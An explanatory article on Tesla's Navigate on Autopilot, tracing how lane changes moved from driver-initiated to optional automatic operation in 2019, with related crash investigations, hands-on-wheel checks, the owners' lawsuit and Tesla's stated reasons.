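# Tesla's Navigate on Autopilot and lane changes without driver confirmation

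## What could a Tesla do on the highway before Navigate on Autopilot?

Navigate on Autopilot is a driver-assistance feature for Tesla cars. On highways, it follows a navigation route, suggests and makes lane changes, and takes interchanges and exits. Tesla released it in the United States in October 2018 and renamed it Navigate on Autosteer in 2026. At first, the driver had to confirm every lane change with the turn signal or the Autopilot stalk. From April 2019, the driver could turn off this requirement, and the car then changed lanes unless the driver stopped it.

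Navigate on Autopilot is part of Autopilot, Tesla's set of functions that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. Most of what it does on the road uses older Autopilot functions, which customers had been using since 2015. Cars with those functions could already steer themselves into the next lane, but only after the driver signalled.

### Partial automation

The standard vocabulary for such systems comes from the *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by SAE International, an engineering standards body. It defines six levels, from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (full driving automation). Autopilot is Level 2, partial automation, which means the system steers and controls speed together while a human watches the road the whole time. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, uses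 much the same definition, and wrote to Tesla that a Level 2 driver must remain "fully and continuously engaged". According to PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public-education handout, a person using these features is still driving, even with both feet off the pedals and no hand steering. The system takes over monitoring the road only at Level 3 and above.

The driver keeps that job because a Level 2 system can handle ordinary traffic smoothly for hours and then miss something that any attentive person would see. On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit the side of a truck turning across a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates serious transport accidents, concluded in 2017 that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path, and that it did not identify this one. The car was travelling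 at 74 mph, and neither the system nor the driver braked. The board calculated that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other and react.

Tesla said from the start that the driver was still responsible for the car. It wrote this in an October 2015 blog post, which GPS World quoted at the time, and compared Autopilot to the systems that airline pilots use in clear conditions.

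### Cruise control, Autosteer and hands on the wheel

Traffic-Aware Cruise Control is Tesla's version of adaptive cruise control. The driver sets a speed and a following distance. The car holds that speed on an open road, brakes to keep its distance behind a slower vehicle, and accelerates again when the lane ahead clears. Autosteer detects lane markings and steers to keep the car centred between them. It cannot run without the cruise control, so a driver "on Autopilot" is normally using both.

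Tesla told owners to use Autosteer on highways with entry and exit ramps, but the software did not enforce this. According to *Restricted Roads*, a page of Tesla's Model S manual, Autosteer limited the car to 5 mph above the speed limit on a road with no centre divider, but it kept steering. The NTSB found no hard limit in the software restricting Autopilot to certain types of road.

To check that someone was supervising, the car measured torque, the twisting force on the steering wheel. The weight of the driver's hands was enough. If the car detected no torque for some time, it displayed a message to hold the wheel, then sounded a chime, then a louder one, then displayed a final message. If the driver ignored all of these, the car slowed to a stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing.

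In the software on the Williston car, the first warning message came after one to five minutes without hands on the wheel at speeds above 45 mph. At 45 mph or less, no message appeared unless the car was cornering hard enough. Tesla tightened the rules in September 2016 with version 8 of the software. Above 45 mph, the first message now came after two minutes on an open road, or three behind another vehicle. Drivers who received three warnings lost Autosteer for an hour or until they restarted the car. NHTSA called this a "strike out" strategy in January 2017, when it closed its own investigation of Autopilot without identifying a defect trend.

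Torque is a poor measure of attention, as the Williston data show. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and the car detected the driver's hands seven times in that period, for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed the first message seven times and sounded the first chime six times, but it never sounded the second chime because the driver touched the wheel each time, which restarted the count. Christopher Hart, a member of the NTSB, wrote in a concurring statement that touching the wheel now and then does not show that a driver is engaged in driving.

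The opposite error also occurred when a driver held the wheel so lightly or evenly that the car did not detect their hands. In 2018 Tesla changed the alert from "Hold Steering Wheel" to "Apply light force to steering wheel", and explained in release notes archived by Not a Tesla App that the new text better described how the detection worked.

### Auto Lane Change

Autosteer and Auto Lane Change reached customers together in October 2015. In the Model S manual, Tesla set out the manoeuvre roughly as follows.

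1. With cruise control and Autosteer running, the driver decides to change lanes and looks around to make sure that the move is safe.
2. The driver engages the turn signal on the side of the target lane.
3. The car goes ahead only if it is travelling at 30 mph or more, its camera has a clear view, it detects no vehicle in the blind spot, and its ultrasonic sensors pick up nothing as far as the centre of the target lane.
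4. The car steers across. Meanwhile the cruise control allows it to accelerate closer than usual to the vehicle in front.
5. Midway, the car has to detect the far marking of the target lane. If it cannot, Auto Lane Change and Autosteer both cancel, and the driver has to steer.
6. The car stops at one lane. To cross another, the driver signals again.

Tesla described a gentler step 5 in a later Model 3 manual. If the car could not find the marking, it would abandon the lane change and return to its original lane.

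The main weakness of the lane-change function was its view to the rear. *Tesla introduces Autopilot Version 7.0* (Bowers, 2015) lists the hardware that Tesla had been fitting since October 2014 as a forward radar, a forward camera and 12 ultrasonic sensors with a reach of 16 feet. Only the ultrasonic sensors covered the sides and back. A car closing at 20 mph crosses 16 feet in about half a second, which leaves far too little time to call off a lane change. Tesla's manual warned that the function could not detect traffic coming up in the target lane, "especially fast moving vehicles from the rear". The driver therefore had to check the blind spots, the lane markings and the surrounding road before signalling. Tesla also told drivers not to use the function on city streets, on sharply winding or slippery roads, or in weather that might obscure the view of the camera and sensors.

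Commentators treated the lane change as the new part. Analysts called it an industry first, according to the Associated Press report *Tesla's autopilot lets cars drive, change lanes themselves* (Durbin, 2015). Mercedes, Audi and Volvo already sold cars that kept their lane and their distance. General Motors was preparing Super Cruise, which would let drivers take their hands off the wheel but would not change lanes. Robohub's *Tesla sends highway cruise update to recent Model S owners* (2015) described the package as a whole as not very different from what other carmakers had shown, but it also singled out the lane changing.

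Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, advised drivers to keep their hands on the wheel because the software was "very new", and said that drivers, not Tesla, would be liable for a crash. Karl Brauer, an analyst at the car-valuation company Kelley Blue Book, told Durbin he worried that, as carmakers kept outdoing one another by small steps, people might not know what the car they were driving could do.

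### New hardware and software updates

A year later, on 19 October 2016, Tesla began equipping every new car with eight cameras covering the full circle around it, ultrasonic sensors with nearly twice the range, a forward radar, and a computer with more than 40 times the power of the old one (Tesla's announcement, reprinted in The Auto Channel's *All Tesla Cars Being Produced Now Have Full Self-Driving Hardware*, 2016). The older cars had a single camera (Fehrenbacher, *Tesla Says All New Cars Now Have Full Self-Driving Tech*, 2016). The extra cameras mattered a good deal for lane changes because they could give the car a view of the lane behind and beside it. In a later Model S manual, Tesla lists both the cameras and the ultrasonic sensors among the means of checking the target lane.

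At first, though, the new cars could do less than the old ones. Tesla had not finished the software, so buyers went without lane keeping, adaptive cruise control and even automatic emergency braking. The company promised to switch these on through wireless ("over the air") updates, and did so in stages. In March 2017, for instance, software version 8.1 brought new Autopilot features to the new cars (Fortune, 2017).

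Tesla had already used over-the-air updates, but now it depended on them. Korosec (2016) wrote in *4 Reasons Why Tesla’s Autonomous Driving Announcement Matters* that the industry had no precedent for loading cars with hardware that might sit unused for years until a download unlocked it. Updates also let Tesla change how a car behaved long after the sale. The stricter hands-on warnings of September 2016 reached the whole fleet this way, without a workshop visit, and new lane-change behaviour could be delivered just as easily.

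Customers paid for the functions separately from the hardware. In 2015 the full set of Autopilot features cost $2,500. For the new cars, Tesla sold a $5,000 package called Enhanced Autopilot, which used four of the eight cameras, according to Business Insider. Tesla advertised that the package could change lanes without driver input, but it still could not when Navigate on Autopilot arrived. Adding another option, Full Self-Driving Capability, brought the total to $8,000, according to Hagens Berman, a law firm that sued Tesla on behalf of owners.

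That lawsuit, filed in April 2017, was about features that were late and erratic. The owners' lawyers complained in the filing that buyers had unwittingly become "beta testers of half-baked software" (Fortune, 2017). The case ended in a $5.4 million settlement.

Tesla's *Autopilot Features*, a chapter of the Model Y manual, labels both Autosteer and Navigate on Autopilot "beta", a term software companies use for a version they release for testing before they consider it finished. Ordinary customers used beta features on public roads. To enable Autosteer, the driver opens a settings menu, reads a pop-up window and touches "Yes".

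Tesla did have a smaller group of testers, the Early Access Program. Electrek's *Tesla says it is starting to give early access software updates* quotes a description of the members as owners who tried new features and gave feedback before Tesla released them to everyone else. They were volunteers and enthusiasts, and in 2019 Tesla also invited people who had bought Full Self-Driving before a price cut, partly as compensation, so the group was unlikely to resemble the average driver. Testers also may not have been free to criticize the features. In 2021 NHTSA wrote to Tesla about reports that testers of a later product, the Full Self-Driving beta, had signed agreements not to share negative information about it, though the letter does not establish that earlier testers had signed the same terms.

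### The five tasks of a lane change

SAE's levels are too coarse to describe what Tesla later changed, because a car can stay at Level 2 while the software takes over one driving task after another. Human-factors researchers have finer scales, but for a lane change it is enough to separate five tasks: deciding to move, choosing the moment, checking the gap, steering, and aborting if something goes wrong. In 2015, Auto Lane Change divided these tasks between the driver and the software as follows:

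| Task | Driver | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to move | Decided alone | No part |
| Choosing the moment | Chose it by engaging the turn signal | Began only if its own conditions held |
| Checking the gap | Checked the blind spots and the road behind, and answered for the result | Held back if its short-range sensors detected a vehicle |
| Steering | Watched, ready to take the wheel | Steered |
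| Aborting | Turned the wheel, braked or pushed the cruise lever away | Cancelled if it could not find the far lane marking |

Checking the gap was the only task that both the driver and the car performed before a lane change. The sensors could detect a car alongside that the driver had overlooked, but not a fast car further back, so a driver who signalled without looking had no other safeguard against it.

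A driver who aborted a lane change by turning the wheel switched off Autosteer but not the cruise control, so the car kept managing its speed until the driver braked or cancelled that too. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reported that the rival systems NHTSA tested let a driver adjust the steering and then resumed by themselves, whereas a Tesla resisted the same adjustment and turned Autosteer off. The agency thought this could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. In 2015, at least, a driver who had to abort had requested the lane change a few seconds earlier, ideally after looking over their shoulder.

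## How did Navigate on Autopilot work, with and without confirmation?

With Auto Lane Change, the driver had to decide when to change lanes. Navigate on Autopilot chose a lane and a reason for moving into it, and the driver approved or ignored the suggestion. Tesla originally planned to release the feature with version 9 of the car's software and have the car make all its own lane changes between on-ramp and off-ramp without driver approval, but pulled it for further validation, according to Electrek's *Tesla releases demo of Navigate on Autopilot with details on the rollout*. Tesla introduced the feature on 26 October 2018, according to Autoblog. In that version, the car stayed in its lane until the driver confirmed the change.

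Owners needed the hardware Tesla had been fitting since October 2016 and had to have bought Enhanced Autopilot or Full Self-Driving Capability. Version 9 also switched on all eight cameras, where Enhanced Autopilot had earlier used four. Engadget's *Tesla’s Navigate on Autopilot takes on LA’s insane freeways* (2018) credits the extra cameras with much of the improvement in how a Model 3 changed lanes. On a short drive, the reporter noticed less hesitation than before and no sudden braking or acceleration once the car was in the new lane.

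### Switching it on and leaving the highway

Unlike Autosteer, Navigate on Autopilot ran only on controlled-access highways, which vehicles enter and leave by ramps. Autosteer also had to be on already, with a destination set in the navigation system.

According to Tesla's release notes, reproduced in Not Tesla App's *Navigate on Autopilot (Beta)*, the driver enabled the feature once in the settings menu, then pressed a button in the list of directions for each route. To start it on the highway, the driver moved the gear lever fully down twice or pulled the cruise stalk twice, depending on the car. The feature worked only after the car had calibrated its cameras and downloaded the latest maps over Wi-Fi.

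The display showed which mode was running. Under Autosteer, two blue lines marked the edges of the lane. Under Navigate on Autopilot, a single blue line showed the car's path ahead, and gray lines could appear beside it to show an upcoming lane change.

When the car left the highway or reached a stretch that the feature did not support, it went back to plain Autosteer. According to a Model 3 manual from the period, the car signaled this with three tones and the return of the two blue lines, and on an off-ramp it also briefly counted down the distance left. The car kept steering and controlling its speed on a ramp that might end at a stop sign, and Tesla warned drivers to be ready to act.

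### Two reasons to change lanes

Tesla divided the lane changes into two types. A route-based lane change kept the car on its navigation route, for example by moving it into the right lane before an exit on the right. A speed-based lane change moved the car past slower traffic so that it could travel at up to the cruising speed the driver had set. The car also suggested moving right, which Tesla called a reminder, when it was in the leftmost lane and not passing anyone.

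A setting controlled whether routes could include carpool lanes, and it applied at all times of day. When it was on, the route used the carpool lane wherever one existed, so a driver travelling alone had to know whether the lane was open to them at that hour.

Drivers could switch off speed-based lane changes and keep the route-based ones. The speed-based setting had four options: Disabled, Mild, Average and Mad Max. According to Tesla's launch post, which Electrek reprinted, the car suggested a lane change on Mild when it was going significantly slower than its set speed, and on Mad Max when it was just below that speed. Average fell in between. The post doesn't give any of these thresholds in miles per hour.

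A few months earlier, Elon Musk had publicly shown the name Mad Max on a settings screen in a prototype of the Semi, Tesla's electric truck. There it applied to Autopilot's "blind spot threshold", as Engadget (2018) reported, a term Musk did not explain. It could mean that the truck would change lanes with another vehicle closer alongside. Tesla described the setting that customers received as controlling how readily the car would look for a faster lane, and wrote in the manual that even on Mad Max the car would change lanes only when this was safe.

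When drivers had to confirm each lane change, the Mad Max setting mostly meant more prompts, which they could ignore. Once a driver turned confirmation off, the setting determined how often the car changed lanes.

### A lane change with confirmation

When confirmation was required, the car first showed its proposed path on the display. For a route-based lane change, it also put a notice at the top of the list of directions. It then displayed a message prompting the driver to confirm. According to Tesla's Model S manual, drivers could confirm by pulling the Autopilot stalk towards them or by engaging the turn signal on the correct side. The Model 3 manual mentions only the turn signal.

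If the driver did neither within three seconds, a chime sounded as a reminder. If the driver confirmed, the car still ran its own checks before changing lanes. Engadget's reporter tapped the turn signal in Los Angeles traffic, and the car merged when it had room.

If the driver kept ignoring the prompt, the car stayed in its lane. It then remained behind the slower vehicle if the suggestion was speed-based, or could miss the exit if it was route-based. Tesla gives the example of a car in the left lane approaching an off-ramp on the right. The feature cannot reach the ramp from there, so the navigation system calculates a new route to the destination.

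Drivers engaged the turn signal as they did in Auto Lane Change, but now a prompt came first. In its launch post, Tesla presented this confirmation as a safety measure, writing that the stalk let it ensure drivers were paying attention "at the exact moment they need to", and that the cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors then added a second layer of protection.

### Exits and interchanges

Confirmation applied only to lane changes. When the car approached an exit or interchange on its route and was already in the correct lane, it switched on the turn signal and steered onto the ramp. Tesla's manuals describe no prompt or driver confirmation at this point.

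During Engadget's test, the reporter was talking and not following the turn-by-turn directions when the indicator came on and the Model 3 began to steer towards an interchange ramp. The reporter, whose hands were on the wheel, checked the surrounding traffic, saw no problem and let the car continue. Lane changes on the same drive, however, required a tap on the turn signal.

From its first release, Navigate on Autopilot took exits unless the driver stopped it. This is easier to accept for an exit than for a lane change, because the driver has chosen the route, the ramp is in a known place, and a car already in the exit lane usually has no traffic to cross. But the ramp may curve sharply or have a queue on it. Tesla told drivers never to rely on the feature to choose the correct lane at an off-ramp, and warned that it might not attempt the exit.

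### The option to turn confirmation off

On 3 April 2019, Tesla began sending US customers an update that let them drop the confirmation for lane changes too. Its announcement, Tesla's *Introducing a More Seamless Navigate on Autopilot* (2019), describes three new settings:

- **Enable at Start of Every Trip** turned the feature on by default for every route, so that the driver no longer had to press the button in the list of directions.
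- **Require Lane Change Confirmation** was on unless the driver set it to "No".
- **Lane Change Notification** controlled how the car alerted the driver to a lane change that it was about to make.

Lane changes therefore worked as they had before the update for drivers who left the settings alone. Drivers who switched off the confirmation first saw an on-screen message, quoted in Digital Trends' *Don’t trust Tesla’s new autonomous lane-changing feature, Consumer Reports warns* (2019). According to the message, the car was still not autonomous, drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel and watch their surroundings, and lane changes might happen quickly at any time.

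Once a driver had turned off confirmation in a menu, the car changed lanes without waiting for approval. According to the Model S manual, it engaged the turn signal, checked for vehicles and objects and, "when appropriate", moved into the next lane. A driver who had also set the feature to start with every trip only had to enter a destination and engage Autopilot on the highway. The car could then make every lane change on the way without requesting confirmation, based on a setting the driver might have chosen months earlier.

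With confirmation off, drivers could choose to be notified of a lane change by a chime, a vibration of the steering wheel, both, or neither. Only cars built after August 2017 could vibrate the wheel. A visual prompt appeared by default, so a driver who chose "Off" would have had to notice the display or the turn signal. The chime was optional even though the car was about to change lanes, whereas the earlier chime reminded drivers to confirm while the car stayed in its lane.

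With confirmation off, the car would change lanes only if it had detected the driver's hands on the wheel. This check partly replaced confirmation by stalk, which required the driver to be awake and have a hand free. But the car still detected hands by measuring torque on the wheel, which a driver looking at a phone could supply by hanging one hand on it. Neither the announcement nor the release notes specify how recently the car must have detected the hands.

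### Ways to cancel

In its announcement, Tesla said the driver could stop a lane change by moving the turn signal or pressing a cancel button that popped up on the touchscreen. *Tesla’s Automatic Lane Changing Requires Significant Driver Intervention* (2019), published seven weeks later by the American product-testing organisation Consumer Reports, also lists the turn signal and adds braking and holding the steering wheel in place.

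These ways of cancelling a lane change differ in what else they switch off. Tesla presents the signal and the touchscreen button as cancelling only the lane change. Pressing the brake also ends Autosteer and the cruise control. Holding the wheel against the car's steering can end Autosteer but leave the cruise control on, as in Auto Lane Change, possibly while the car is partly in another lane. A driver who only wants to refuse one lane change therefore does best to use the signal early.

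It is less clear how late a driver could cancel a lane change with the turn signal. According to Tesla's *Auto Lane Change*, part of a 2018 Model 3 manual, switching off the signal cancelled the older function only until the car crossed the lane line, after which the driver had to steer or brake. Consumer Reports wrote that a driver could cancel one of the new lane changes "at any time" while it was in progress, with any of its three methods. Tesla wrote only about cancelling before the car made the lane change.

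The Model 3's only screen is in the middle of the dashboard, so a driver who reaches for the touchscreen button has to look away from the road just when they need to watch the neighbouring lane.

In Navigate on Autopilot, the driver uses the turn signal lever to approve a suggested lane change when confirmation is on, and to cancel a lane change when confirmation is off. Anyone who changes the setting, or shares a car with someone who has, must remember which applies.

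### Passing a truck before an exit

An invented example shows how the two modes differ. A Tesla is in the right lane of a highway with two lanes in each direction. The driver has set the cruise control to 70 mph and the speed-based setting to Average. Three miles before the exit on its route, which is on the right, the car comes up behind a truck doing 60 mph. Suppose the speed difference is large enough, and the exit far enough away, for the software to propose passing.

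Driving the three miles at 70 mph instead of 60 mph saves only about 26 seconds out of three minutes. To pass a truck, the car has to change lanes twice. Passing takes around half a minute and 0.6 miles if the car starts 180 feet behind a 70-foot truck and returns to the right lane 180 feet in front of it.

With confirmation on, the car slows to 60 mph behind the truck and the display suggests the left lane. The driver checks the mirrors, looks over the left shoulder, sees a car coming up fast and waits. After three seconds the chime sounds, but the Tesla stays behind the truck. Once the other car has passed, the driver turns on the left signal, and the Tesla runs its checks, moves over and accelerates past the truck.

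The car now has to move back to the right for the exit, and the display suggests this too. The driver looks for the truck, decides there is enough room in front of it and turns on the right turn signal. If the driver ignored this second prompt, the Tesla would stay in the left lane, miss the exit and show a new route. The Tesla would have followed the truck to the exit and arrived less than half a minute later if the driver had ignored the first prompt.

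With confirmation off, the car slows behind the truck in the same way, and then its left signal comes on without any action by the driver. If the Tesla's cameras detect the fast car still approaching from behind, the Tesla should stay in its lane. If they don't, the driver has to notice the signal or the notification, look back, recognise the danger and cancel the lane change before the two cars get too close. After passing the truck, the Tesla signals right and moves back in front of it. The driver has to judge that gap too, while the car is already preparing to move into it.

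Without the confirmation requirement, a driver who only keeps both hands on the wheel will pass the truck and return to the right lane, while the same driver would still be behind the truck if the car required confirmation. In both modes, the car signals at the exit, steers onto the ramp and then sounds its tones as it goes back to Autosteer.

The five tasks of a lane change are now divided as follows:

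| Task | Confirmation on | Confirmation off |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to move | The car suggests a lane change, and the driver accepts or ignores it | The car starts a lane change, and the driver can cancel it |
| Choosing the moment | The driver chooses when to confirm, and the car then waits until its own checks are clear | The car chooses, if it has detected hands on the wheel |
| Checking the gap | The driver looks before confirming, and the car checks as well | The car checks, and the driver has to look after noticing the notification or the signal |
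| Steering | The car steers while the driver watches | The car steers while the driver watches |
| Aborting | The driver brakes, takes the wheel or uses the signal; the car returns to its lane if it cannot find the far marking | The same, with a cancel button on the touchscreen as well |

### How long the driver has to react

With confirmation off, the time between the first warning and the first sideways movement matters a great deal, but nobody appears to have published a measurement of it for Navigate on Autopilot. The three seconds in Tesla's manual refers to the wait before the reminder chime when confirmation is on. Tesla does not state the minimum time the car must signal before it moves, or how far ahead of the movement the chime or vibration comes.

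Researchers have timed lane changes by similar systems. Mattas, Vass and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes*, recorded 692 lane changes, some manual and some assisted, by six cars of unnamed makes on Interstate 24 near Nashville. One car, which suggested lane changes and made them after the driver confirmed, completed the whole manoeuvre in less than six seconds. Another could change lanes without a request or a confirmation. Some of these lane changes took longer than the ones that drivers requested from the same car, and the researchers thought its developer might have allowed time for the driver to realise what was happening. These times don't show how long the indicator had been flashing before the car began to move.

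In *Beyond the Proving Ground*, Cellina, Kriston and colleagues (2026) started 27 assisted lane changes on a French motorway, using a car whose make they did not give. The delay between switching on the turn signal and crossing the lane line varied between attempts, and they could not quantify it. They had marked both moments by hand from video, to the nearest second, which is coarse for a delay that may last only a few seconds.

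*Characterizing the use of Tesla's Auto Lane Change Feature in Driver-Initiated Maneuvers* (2022) draws on a larger set of Tesla data, with 5,154 manual and automatic lane changes from 691 hours of driving by 19 people. The drivers started these lane changes themselves, and a driver who has just turned on the signal does not need a warning. These drivers changed lanes by hand more often than with the automatic function, even though they used Autopilot for most of their motorway driving.

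The remaining evidence is anecdotal. In *Navigate on autopilot signaling lane change too late*, a thread on the Tesla Motors Club forum, one owner estimated that the car signalled about one second before starting its manoeuvre at an off-ramp. The owner could never tell whether the car was going to take the exit or needed help, and wanted three to five seconds of signalling. This is one person's impression, and it concerns only exits.

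Five seconds is enough time for a driver to check the mirror, glance over a shoulder and move a lever. In one second, a car at 70 mph travels about 100 feet, and a driver who looks up at the first flash will probably still be looking when the car starts to change lanes. If the lane isn't clear, the driver then has to break off a lane change already under way.

### Tesla's warnings

In its announcement, Tesla said the notifications gave drivers a chance to check their surroundings and decide whether to cancel a lane change before the car made it. In the manual, however, Tesla warns drivers who turn off confirmation that lane changes "can occur quickly and suddenly", and tells them to keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the path ahead. These statements are hard to reconcile, because a sudden lane change leaves little chance to check anything, and a driver watching the path ahead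 is not looking at the lane beside or behind the car.

Tesla also warns that the feature may not recognise oncoming vehicles, stationary objects or special-use lanes, such as bicycle, carpool and emergency vehicle lanes. It advises extra care around blind corners, interchanges and ramps, where obstacles can appear quickly. Near construction zones, complicated cloverleaf interchanges and exits with several lanes, the software may be unable to work out which lane to use. The car then alerts the driver that it is trying to manoeuvre and may need assistance, and the driver must be ready to act at once.

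Navigate on Autopilot steers through Autosteer, so Autosteer's limits apply as well. Tesla's *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings*, a chapter of the Model Y manual, lists worn or confusing lane markings, direct sunlight, hills and toll booths among the conditions in which Autosteer is particularly unlikely to work as intended. Autosteer will not steer around an object partly in the lane, and in some cases it may not stop for one that blocks the lane completely.

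Drivers were just as responsible for the car before April 2019, but by confirming a lane change they at least chose when to accept that responsibility. With confirmation turned off, a driver has to be ready for a lane change whenever Navigate on Autopilot is running.

### The setting in 2026

The feature, now called Navigate on Autosteer, still offers both modes. According to the *Autosteer* chapter of Tesla's US Model 3 manual, as of July 2026, Require Lane Change Confirmation is on by default in cars that have the setting. The driver confirms with the turn signal, and the reminder chime still sounds after three seconds. The notification choices and the Mild, Average and Mad Max options are unchanged. A newer setting lets drivers stop the car from trying to leave the passing lane when it is not overtaking. The car still signals and steers itself onto the ramp at exits and interchanges.

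Tesla's *Navigate on Autosteer*, from the manual for older Model S cars, keeps the 2019 description of both modes almost word for word, along with the warning about sudden lane changes.

The checks on the driver have changed more. Autosteer still checks for slight resistance at the steering wheel, but it may also use a cabin camera to check where the driver's hands are. A driver who repeatedly ignores the warnings loses Autosteer for the rest of the drive, which Tesla counts as a "strikeout". After five strikeouts, Tesla suspends Autosteer in that car for a week. It removes a strikeout after three and a half days without another. Taking over from the car does not count against the driver, and Tesla writes that it expects drivers to do so.

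## Why did Tesla remove the confirmation?

Tesla began selling lane changes without driver input in October 2016, two years before it released Navigate on Autopilot. The confirmation was a temporary restriction on a feature customers had already paid for, and on the day Tesla introduced it, the company announced that owners would later be able to switch it off. Tesla therefore removed the restriction in April 2019 partly to deliver, late, what it had advertised. It is harder to establish why Tesla thought the restriction was no longer needed by then, and whether money affected the date.

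### What Tesla advertised in 2016

Tesla's website said that Enhanced Autopilot would "automatically change lanes without requiring driver input", move from one freeway to another, and exit near the destination, according to a copy of the description that an owner posted in *The All Things Enhanced AP Thread* on the Tesla Motors Club forum. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Self-Driving Car Video & More Details* (2016) quotes more of the description. On the freeway, the car would work out which lane it needed and when, and would look for chances to move to a faster lane when stuck behind slower traffic. Navigate on Autopilot later made both kinds of lane change, route-based and speed-based.

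Tesla expected to finish validating the software and send it to cars in December 2016, then about two months away, subject to regulatory approval. The owner who started the forum thread thought the package was close to Level 3, where the car takes over monitoring the road.

On 31 December 2016, Musk announced on Twitter that new Autopilot software was going to 1,000 cars that evening. Tesla would check for problems, then send it to the rest of the fleet the following week (Morris, 2017). The software enabled Autosteer, cruise control and forward collision warnings, according to Inverse's *Tesla Just Launched Its Futuristic "Enhanced Autopilot" Update*. In the release notes, Tesla told owners that the rollout would be "measured and cautious" until the company had gained confidence over several hundred million miles of real-world use. Tesla would improve the package as it dealt with corner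 cases, rare situations that software may handle badly.

Version 8.1 added automatic lane changes to these newer cars in March 2017, but the driver had to start each one with the turn signal, Digital Trends reported. Older Teslas had had the same feature since 2015.

### The owners' lawsuit

The owners who sued in April 2017 complained about this gap between what Tesla had advertised and what their cars could do. Fortune reported that Tesla called the suit a "disingenuous attempt to secure attorney's fee posing as legitimate legal action". Tesla later argued in court that it had been open with customers and that the release date had always been uncertain.

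The two sides settled in 2018. Under the *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2018), Tesla admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to pay $5,415,280 into a fund for US buyers of Enhanced Autopilot, a $5,000 package, whose Model S or Model X had arrived by 30 September 2017. After legal costs and payments to the five named owners, about $4.4 million was left for the 32,410 buyers, an average of about $136 each.

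Tesla admitted the delay in a statement quoted in Electrek's *Tesla agrees to partially reimburse people who bought Autopilot 2.0*. The company wrote that the features had taken longer than it "would have liked or initially expected", and that it would compensate customers in other countries on the same terms, though it had no legal obligation to. Electrek's reporter blamed the delay on Tesla's split with Mobileye, which had supplied the vision technology for the first Autopilot cars, and on turnover among the leaders of the Autopilot team. He didn't believe that Tesla had deliberately misled buyers, and thought that whoever set the dates had expected to meet them.

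In the agreement, Tesla also "reaffirms its commitment to release" any Enhanced Autopilot features that were still missing. The clause doesn't list those features or set a deadline. Electrek identified two: Smart Summon, which drives the car through a parking lot to its owner, and On-ramp to Off-ramp, which was the 2016 website's heading for what became Navigate on Autopilot.

Freeman (2018), the judge in *Dean Sheikh et al v. Tesla, Inc*, gave a different account when she approved the settlement on 2 November 2018, writing that Tesla had delivered substantially all of the promised features by September 2017. But she took this from a motion that the owners' lawyers had filed in support of the settlement, and by then neither side had much reason to dispute it. When she signed the order, Navigate on Autopilot had been on general release for a week, and drivers still had to confirm every lane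 change.

The settlement gave Tesla a reason to finish the feature, but it doesn't explain why Tesla chose April 2019. Tesla hadn't promised a date, and the buyers in the settlement had given up their claims over the delay.

### From version 9 to the April 2019 release

Testers in the Early Access Program received Navigate on Autopilot in late September 2018 as part of version 9, according to Teslarati. On 5 October, Musk tweeted that Tesla would spend a few more weeks validating it, and the company released version 9 to other owners without the feature. Later that month Tesla sent it to a limited group, and on 26 October began the wide release, now with the confirmation. Teslarati described this version as toned down from the one early testers had received.

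Tesla said in its Navigate on Autopilot launch post, as quoted by Teslarati, that future versions would let customers "waive the confirmation requirement if they choose to". Most owners had not yet seen a confirmation prompt when Tesla announced this.

In March 2019, Tesla sent early-access testers a version that let them turn off the confirmation, according to Electrek's *Tesla releases new 'more seamless' Navigate on Autopilot feature to wider fleet*. Tesla began the general release in the United States on 3 April (Autoblog, 2019), 27 months after the date on the 2016 website.

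### Musk's account in January 2019

Between those two releases, Musk told investors that Tesla had kept the confirmation to make sure it had taken care of any "strange corner cases", according to Tesla's *TSLA Q4 2018 Earnings Call*. An investor had asked when customers would start to see full self-driving features. Musk replied that "full self-driving capability" already existed on the highway, from on-ramp to exit, including passing other cars and taking interchanges. He said Tesla would send out an update in a few weeks with the option of removing what he called stalk confirmation, wherever regulators approved it, and described riding with the confirmation off as "quite sublime".

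On this account, the confirmation was a precaution for a test period. If the software proposes a bad lane change, the driver can decline it, and Tesla can look for the fault before it lets the car change lanes on its own. Once such faults are rare enough, the confirmation is no longer needed. In its December 2016 release notes, Tesla had similarly planned to loosen restrictions as it gained experience.

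Three months before the call, however, Tesla had given another reason for requiring confirmation. Its launch post said that using the stalk helped ensure drivers were paying attention at the moment of the lane change. That reason still applies when the software improves, and a driver's attention may even drift more as the car makes fewer mistakes, because there is less to correct. In April 2019, Tesla replaced part of this check by allowing unconfirmed lane changes only when the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel. But hands on the wheel are weaker evidence of attention than deliberately confirming a particular lane change.

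Musk's phrase "full self-driving capability" also fits badly with Tesla's instructions to drivers. *About Autopilot*, a chapter from a later edition of the Model S manual, tells drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times and always be prepared to take immediate action. It warns that ignoring this could cause serious injury or death.

Musk's statement and the manual can be reconciled if he meant only that the car could perform each manoeuvre on a highway trip, since the manual concerns what happens when it performs one badly. But Musk told investors that the car came to a stop after the exit, while according to Tesla's manuals it returned to plain Autosteer on the ramp, and drivers were instructed to be ready to act.

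Electrek raised much the same objection the day after the call. Its reporter had used the feature for long distances without any input, but wrote that he still had to monitor it constantly because its mistakes could be dangerous. He wouldn't have called it full self-driving on the highway.

### Tesla's stated reasons

In the April announcement, Tesla justified the new option by saying that drivers in the Early Access Program liked it. Tesla also said it had reviewed cases in which drivers took over and found that both versions offered "comparable levels of safety" when used properly.

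Many owners very likely found the confirmation tedious. According to the same announcement, drivers had made more than 9 million suggested lane changes in 66 million miles with the feature, or about one every seven miles. That is around 40 confirmations on a 300-mile trip, not counting prompts the driver ignored. A driver who almost always agrees with the car may reasonably see little point in confirming each lane change.

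Owners who wanted the confirmation could keep it, which makes the change easier to defend as a response to customers than if Tesla had removed the confirmation for everyone.

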